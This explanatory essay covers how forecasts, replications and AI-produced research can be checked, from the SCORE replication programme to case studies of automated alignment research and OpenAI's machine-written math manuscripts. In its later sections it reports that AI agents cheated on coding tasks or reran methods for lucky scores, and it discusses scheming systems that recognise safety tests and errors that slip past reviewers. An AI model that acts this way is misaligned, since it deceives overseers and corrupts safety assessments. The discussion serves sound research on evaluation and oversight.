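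Researchers can test whether good process leads to accuracy. In their article on managing intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers pointed out that the US agencies had supervisors' ratings of how analysts worked and could compare them with the analysts' accuracy. They warned that supervisors might give higher ratings to people they agreed with. Such a comparison would provide evidence that the rated qualities matter, which the studies of tradecraft ratings lack.

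The best experimental evidence favours including outcomes. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned over a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. They found long-term benefits from outcome accountability, contrary to earlier research suggesting that it harms judgement. But tournament organisers choose questions that will resolve, while a firm that commissions one memo about one price rise has little to score except the procedure.

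### Replication as a delayed check

A published research finding also implies that a new study of the same question should give a similar result. The SCORE programme, funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, tested this on papers from the social and behavioural sciences. The Center for Open Science, which coordinated much of the programme, summarises it in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) and distinguishes three checks.

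Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and analysis. Data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers assessed. Of 143 papers tested, 74% reproduced at least approximately. Robustness means getting a similar result from other reasonable analyses of the same data. Across 100 papers, 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion. Replication uses new data, so it is the only one of the three that depends on something the original researchers hadn't seen.

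In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. By the most common criterion, a statistically significant result in the same pattern as the original, 49.3% of the papers replicated. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Small replication samples don't explain this well, since the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

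However, a replication is harder to interpret than a load record. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of replication success, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the new data with the original data, so the original result counted as evidence for itself. Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same study. For example, if a 2009 experiment showed Americans a picture of President Obama, a replication today could use Obama or the current president. Choosing between them requires a theory of which feature of the picture mattered.

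Teams chose which papers to replicate based on cost, data and available expertise, so the replicated papers were not a random sample. They started replications of 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers and completed 164. The results came out 7 to 17 years after the papers, and other researchers and policymakers may have acted on the original findings by then.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

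If credibility ratings predicted replication well, readers wouldn't have to wait for replications. SCORE tested two ways of collecting human predictions, which Mody and colleagues describe in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*. In one, people traded assets whose value depended on whether a claim replicated. In the other, small groups discussed each claim and gave estimates, which the researchers combined.

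Both did better than chance. With either method, a claim that replicated had about a 76% chance of a higher rating than one that didn't. When the researchers turned the ratings into yes/no predictions, the markets were right 73% of the time and the groups 68%. Only 37 replications were available for this test, though, which leaves a margin of error of about 15 points either way. (The Center's announcement gives 76% and 78%, using the best-performing measure for each method.)

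Experts can also make worse forecasts than someone who knows nothing about the subject. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, specialists gave probabilities for five replications in cancer biology, all of which failed. Their average Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. Five studies are too few to establish how well cancer researchers predict replications, but they show that a whole field can be too optimistic at once, an error that averaging forecasts from more of the same experts wouldn't have fixed.

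Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found that markets have some predictive power but that running a replication is much more informative. SCORE seems to support the same conclusion. Human ratings could help researchers choose which findings to test first, but they are a poor substitute for the tests.

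The AI systems in SCORE did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three systems whose predictions loosely matched human ratings but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The New York Times (2026) described the predictions slightly more favorably, as not entirely random but far from perfect. The systems' design may be partly responsible, because the researchers built them to predict what human experts would say. Experts make mistakes themselves, and a system that predicts their judgments imperfectly can easily lose most of their accuracy.

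### Training on resolved questions

Developers can instead train a system on recorded outcomes. The Center for Open Science has tested this in a competition where teams submit the probability that each claim will replicate. After the first round, the organisers released the replication results so that teams could train on them before the second. The table uses each team's best model.

| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat a constant 50% | How much more often the top-rated fifth of claims replicated than the bottom fifth |
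|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 percentage points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 percentage points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 percentage points |

The jump in the second round suggests that results from the first helped, although seven new teams also joined and the others had time to improve. The Center for Open Science said in its account of that round that automated prediction would have to score consistently below 0.20 to be a viable way of evaluating research.

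The third round, in 2026, drew its claims from a different project, on health behaviour. Models still ranked stronger claims above weaker ones, but their calibration got worse, and the claims they rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than predicted. The replication rate was 46%, compared with 52% and 55% in the earlier rounds, and the Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have expected the earlier rates. It also cautions that 41 claims is a small sample. In every round, choosing each team's best model after seeing the results also makes performance look better than it was. Machine forecasts of replication have improved a good deal since SCORE, but they are not reliable enough for a journal to reject papers based on them.

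Developers can also train language models on resolved questions. The model writes several answers, each ending in a probability, and the reward for each is the negative of its Brier score. The reward depends only on the probability and the outcome, so the model can't increase it by writing what a judge would like. But a single outcome is a noisy signal. If an event with a 60% chance happens, an answer that said 90% gets a higher reward than one that said 60%, and training reinforces the reasoning that preceded it. Averaging out this noise requires a large set of varied questions.

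One common training method can prevent the luck in outcomes from evening out. The policy update used with rubrics divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Suppose the true probability is 60% and the model writes two answers, 90% and 70%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.33 and 0.25, and lower is better, so training should favour 70%. But after the division, the better of two answers always gets an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however large the difference between their rewards. The 90% answer scores better whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Its average advantage is therefore $0.6-0.4=0.2$, and training pushes the model towards overconfidence. Without the division, its average advantage is −0.04, and training pushes the model towards 70%.

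Leakage is a more familiar problem. Waiting for new events is slow, so developers often test models on questions that have already resolved and ask them to answer as if from an earlier date. But the answers may have been in the training data. A model that has memorized the outcomes of a fifth of the questions and assigns 50% to the rest scores $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.20$, the Center's threshold, without any ability to forecast.

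A model limited to searching web pages from before the event can still find the outcome, because publishers update old pages and add links to newer stories. The question itself can also hint at the outcome. Someone who writes a question today about whether two firms merged last March probably chose those firms because something happened. The safest test uses events that haven't happened yet when the model answers. In the competition's third round, five of the 46 claims had no completed replication when the Center scored the results, so there was no result to find for at least those five.

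### Accurate forecasts and good reasoning

A long record of accurate forecasts is good evidence that a forecaster has a method that works, but weaker evidence for the reasoning published with them. An analyst could copy her probabilities from a betting market, write any explanation she liked, and still have as good a Brier score as the market. A language model trained on resolved questions can also write any explanation, since its reward depends only on the final number.

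A true theory can also produce a wrong forecast, for example when an unforeseeable shock intervenes. Tetlock and Mellers point out that such shocks sometimes make a far-fetched theory look right. The memo's forecast has the same weakness, because a repaired payment system would also reduce losses.

Forecasts are much better evidence about reasoning when rival explanations predict different outcomes. Suppose the provider repairs its fault and the price stays high. Analysts who blame the price give a 15% chance that quarterly losses will drop below 3%, and those who blame the cards give 85%. If losses drop below 3%, the odds in favour of the card explanation rise by a factor of 85/15, or nearly six. This one question separates the two explanations better than dozens on which both groups agree. A third explanation, such as a seasonal recovery, might also have predicted the drop, so the firm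 should also get a forecast based on that explanation.

This method works only if people propose the rival explanations beforehand. If every analyst blames the price, they will all forecast continued losses, and when they all turn out to be wrong, readers will at least learn that something is missing, which few checks on the memo's text would show.

### Claims that events can't settle

Some forecasts resolve too late to be useful. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* looked back at 40 technologies that the magazine *Technology Review* had predicted would be breakthroughs. After 10 to 15 years, only four had passed \$10 billion in sales. The paper acknowledges that even 10 to 15 years may be too early to judge, but by then the forecasts can no longer help anyone decide which technologies to fund. Sales are also only a proxy for a technology's importance, since a technology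 can matter without selling much.

The events that matter most may be too rare to score properly. If an analyst gives each of 200 possible disasters a 1% chance and one of them happens, her average Brier score is 0.005, close to the perfect score of 0. Tetlock and Mellers remark that analysts shouldn't expect public praise if their only mistake was about World War III. A scoring rule can give more weight to missed disasters, but choosing that weight requires a value judgment.

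Outcomes also tend to be a poor test of useful advice, because people act on the advice and change the outcome. Suppose an analyst says there is a 90% chance that the firm will lose another 8% of its customers next quarter because of rejected cards. The head of sales has the fault repaired, and losses fall to 3%. The forecast scores 0.81, close to the worst possible score, because the firm acted on it. The analyst can avoid this by adding "if the firm changes nothing", but then the forecast can never be scored once the firm acts.

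Later events can't settle the memo's causal claim either, because they won't show who would have stayed at the old price. A firm that makes hundreds of similar decisions could at least test its analysts' advice overall by following it in a random half of those decisions and comparing the results.

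## Case reports of AI systems doing research

AI systems now do research in which a program or an experiment can settle some claims, while others can only be argued about. This matters especially in alignment research, because developers may hand much of that work to AI systems and would then have to decide which results to believe. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research into three classes by how people can evaluate it.

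### Three classes of research

In what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" work, evaluators mainly ask whether a metric, such as how often a model repeats a user's false belief, has improved. Normal science raises fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed, but new data limit the possible answers. Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because people are fairly good at checking proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the far future, evaluators rely almost entirely on thinking and arguing.

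The classes depend on which checks are available when someone needs a verdict, not on how much thought the work took. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions. The causal claim in the memo that blames a price rise for lost customers is normal science if the firm can run a price experiment before deciding. It becomes conceptual research if the decision is due tomorrow, because the head of sales can then only think about it.

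Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic. He considers much alignment research to be normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Experiments on AI models also run faster than experiments on cells, and researchers can inspect a model's internals. Poor evaluation would hold back AI in biology and business too, so companies have commercial reasons to improve evaluation.

His main proposal is to automate experimental research first and use it to find better ways to evaluate conceptual research. For example, AI researchers could run many studies in which they plant mistakes in philosophical arguments or test whether a debate leads an uninformed judge to a known answer.

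Carlsmith also sees limits to this optimism. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance after a serious safety error. Evaluators also rely on what they know about an author. In his example, a detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect couldn't have invented it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

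One objection raised in discussion of the essay is that normal science depends on conceptual work. Suppose two methods of measuring how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical give 1 and 10 milliseconds, and both results replicate. Repeating the experiments won't explain the difference. Someone has to suspect that the first method instead measures how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells.

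Carlsmith answers that researchers can test this explanation once somebody proposes it. That doesn't help if an AI system reports that an analysis is missing nothing, because that claim is as hard to confirm in normal science as it is for the memo.

Another objection is that commercial incentives may not lead to better evaluation. A company could tell an AI system to earn money, wait a year, have accountants check for fraud, and then reward the system. This could automate a lot of profitable work without anyone learning to judge a plan in advance. Carlsmith had already noted that such slow rewards are hard to train on, so it is unclear how far companies could get this way.

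### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are more worried. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps to show that the next one is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the systems doing the research is scheming.

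Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria that fuzzy tasks lack. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't say exactly how they know. The problem is fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, such as deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a system's behaviour after release.

Experts can share a mistake for decades, as 19th-century physicists did when they believed light travelled through an invisible "aether". Experiments eventually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this kind of correction, because the first clear sign of a mistake might be a dangerous system already in use.

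They also expect AI systems' errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Some errors may be unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. The volume of AI research may also force reviewers to hurry, and some arguments may be too hard for people to follow.

Training for human approval lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in a batch of reports, and reviewers would catch 80 of them. Training then removes 90% of the errors that reviewers catch and none of the others, leaving 8 and 20. The reports are much better, but reviewers now catch only 29% of the remaining errors. They still miss 20, and would miss more if training also made wrong claims more convincing, as seems to have happened in Wen's flawed experiment with time-limited judges.

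Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models already do bad work under pressure. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. But testers caught those attempts, so the result provides little evidence about how many errors go undetected.

### Ten papers with one assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when the uncertainty reported in each underlying paper is correct. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a system isn't scheming but share an assumption about how such systems work. Treating the papers as independent makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

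In an invented numerical example, the chance that a system is scheming is 50% before anyone tests it. Each paper reports that the system passed a different test. A system that isn't scheming always passes. A scheming system passes half the time if it can't recognise the test, and always if it can. Each paper assumes that the system can't recognise the test, and this assumption has an 80% chance of being true.

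A scheming system therefore passes any one test with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$. If the assumption held or failed separately for each paper, it would pass all ten with probability

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006.$$

But if the system can recognise either all the tests or none of them, the probability is

$$0.8 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.2 \approx 0.201.$$

Dividing each of these by itself plus one gives the chance that a system that passed is scheming.

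| Evidence | Chance that the system is scheming |
|---|---|
| One paper | 37.5% |
| Ten papers, each with a separate assumption | 0.6% |
| Ten papers with the same assumption | 16.7% |
| The same ten, plus one with a separate assumption | 10.8% |

Mistaking the third case for the second understates the risk by a factor of almost 28. Further papers with the same assumption hardly reduce the risk, because it can't fall below one in six. A single paper with a different assumption reduces it more than any number of them.

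In practice, nobody knows all the shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. AI researchers with the same training may also make the same mistakes. An assessment could use only a few key papers, but if an AI system chooses them, people have to trust its judgement.

### Two remedies and a test

One remedy is to train a system on tasks that are easier to supervise and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. For example, it could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then design new experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the system learns to predict the results of bad tests. They also argue that without a way to judge the harder task, nobody can measure whether the skill carried over.

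The other remedy is to divide a hard judgement into easier ones that people can check. Some of the parts will still be hard, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of untrained people could judge new work in string theory, even if the task were split into small pieces.

Combining the parts also raises the problem with correlated evidence that Bowkis and colleagues describe in debate. In the example above, ten reviewers could each correctly report a 37.5% chance of scheming given their paper, but a method that treated their answers as independent evidence would still arrive at 0.6%.

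To test such remedies, Bowkis and colleagues propose using research completed too recently for a model to have seen it in training. In one version, an agent gets the notes and code from partway through a finished project, and researchers compare its progress with that of people. Carlsmith suggests a similar test in which physicists from other fields use an AI system to try to reproduce string theory results withheld from its training.

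These tests are more realistic than tests with planted errors because the questions come from real research. But published answers can be wrong, as the replication studies show. Projects with settled answers are also probably easier to judge than disputed ones, so success on them might not predict success on disputed projects.

### Automated researchers with a score to raise

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on ten problems that benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small model and shared their results. The agents could try each method for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program then scored it.

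The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

A method that raised a score from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

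The top-ranked method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model on an additional benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is good evidence that the agents did more than exploit the benchmarks they were optimising. When they optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, which is a good reason to use several.

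The comparison with people is less convincing. Twenty-eight alignment researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers addressed. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of about two points, the top-scoring one would look around five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

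They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these involved rerunning an unchanged method to get a lucky score. But Claude Opus 4.8 also made the final decision on which suspicious attempts were cheating, so if it tends to miss some kinds of cheating, the true rate is higher. This is the kind of shared error that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

In another experiment, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The agent optimised for the simulated conversations in this experiment, so they are weaker evidence of general improvement than in the main study.

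Before any agent started, people had already done much of the fuzzy work by deciding which failures mattered and which benchmarks measured them well enough. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to open-ended research, and that benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use.

### Two open questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much less direction. They took research questions from two unpublished conference submissions and asked an agent to write a paper on each. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a prediction model was built for. The original authors then reviewed the resulting papers.

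Each agent had six days, \$3,000 of model use, and access to graphics processors and the open web. Like Chen's agents, they ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They reviewed the literature, fixed computing problems and ran hundreds of experiments. People extended the deadline, asked for clearer writing and fixed one software bug, but the agents did the rest of the engineering.

The original authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the data paper 1 out of 6, both rejections. They thought the initial ideas were reasonable, but the agents abandoned their more ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. On the data question, the agent tried six statistics, found that none helped, and concluded that no useful signal of that kind existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

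The agents also had AI reviewers. Their own reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same problems as the original authors. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether the stricter reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected anything, because both papers were bad.

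The main verdicts in this study are also readers' judgements rather than outcomes. The reviewers were coauthors of the study, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon start improving themselves uncontrollably, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the design. Bias probably doesn't explain everything, because the scores were low and the criticisms were specific. Much of the underlying material is public, so others can judge it themselves.

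A second run on the data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, showed many of the same failures, although this agent did find suitable real data. It spent its whole \$3,000 budget in just over two days, while the first two agents had left more than half of theirs unspent.

This design is close to the test on completed research that Bowkis and colleagues propose, because the agents couldn't look up the original findings. But here the authors judged whether the papers were good enough for a conference, not whether the agents had reached the same answer.

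### Mathematics with and without formal proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI says some results without a Lean version could contain errors.

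Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean. For these, nobody has to trust the model or a reader's impression that the argument is sound. As with any formal proof, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, and Lean can't determine whether a result is new or important.

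The other proofs need expert readers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published in February with its attempts at ten research problems, notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI considered at least five of the attempts likely to be correct after expert feedback. It also reports that OpenAI had been confident in another attempt that experts then judged incorrect.

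The new collection also needed corrections almost immediately. Techno-Science reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. One error could affect three manuscripts because a family may contain several consequences of the same result. Counting the 722 manuscripts as 722 independent discoveries would therefore repeat the mistake in the ten-paper example. The withdrawals don't provide an error rate, because nobody could have checked the whole collection in a day.

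OpenAI chose which results to publish, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes them as the ones the company judged significant enough. If each of the 372 families solved one problem, they would cover about 9% of the 4,000 problems. The model's success rate could be higher, because some of its other answers may have been right but uninteresting.

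Outsiders also can't repeat the evaluation. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts. OpenAI released summaries of some of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used, and the number of problems attempted. But according to International Business Times, OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, and the panel hasn't endorsed the findings.

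### What a few cases can support

A single case can show that something is possible. For example, one correct formal proof of an open problem shows that a model can produce such a proof, even if the company chose its best result to publish. But that selection makes it impossible to tell how often the model succeeds.

Failures are harder to generalise from. If agents succeeded on three-quarters of questions like those in Kirgis's study, they would still fail on both of two questions about 6% of the time. The result is more informative than this calculation suggests, because the agents' logs show the same failures recurring across runs and with a second model. But the logs can't show that agents would fail on most open questions, or that newer models would fail on these two.

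Chen's and Kirgis's studies used the same model, so a difference between models can't explain why one set of agents succeeded and the other failed, but their working conditions might. Chen's agents got a numerical score after every attempt and could build on one another's methods, while Kirgis's agents got written criticism and had to decide for themselves what would count as success. The data question could have had a score too, such as how accurately a detector recognises changes in real data. Researchers could test how much a score matters by giving some agents this one as a target and letting others choose their own.

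None of the three cases directly tests the main fear of Bowkis and colleagues, because an error that every reviewer missed would appear in these reports as a success. Kirgis's reviewers easily saw that the papers were bad, which suggests that current agents' failures on open questions are often visible. But the case doesn't show whether reviewers would catch a wrong paper that looked good. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers a mix of right and wrong AI-written papers on questions with known but unpublished answers and counting how many wrong ones they accept.
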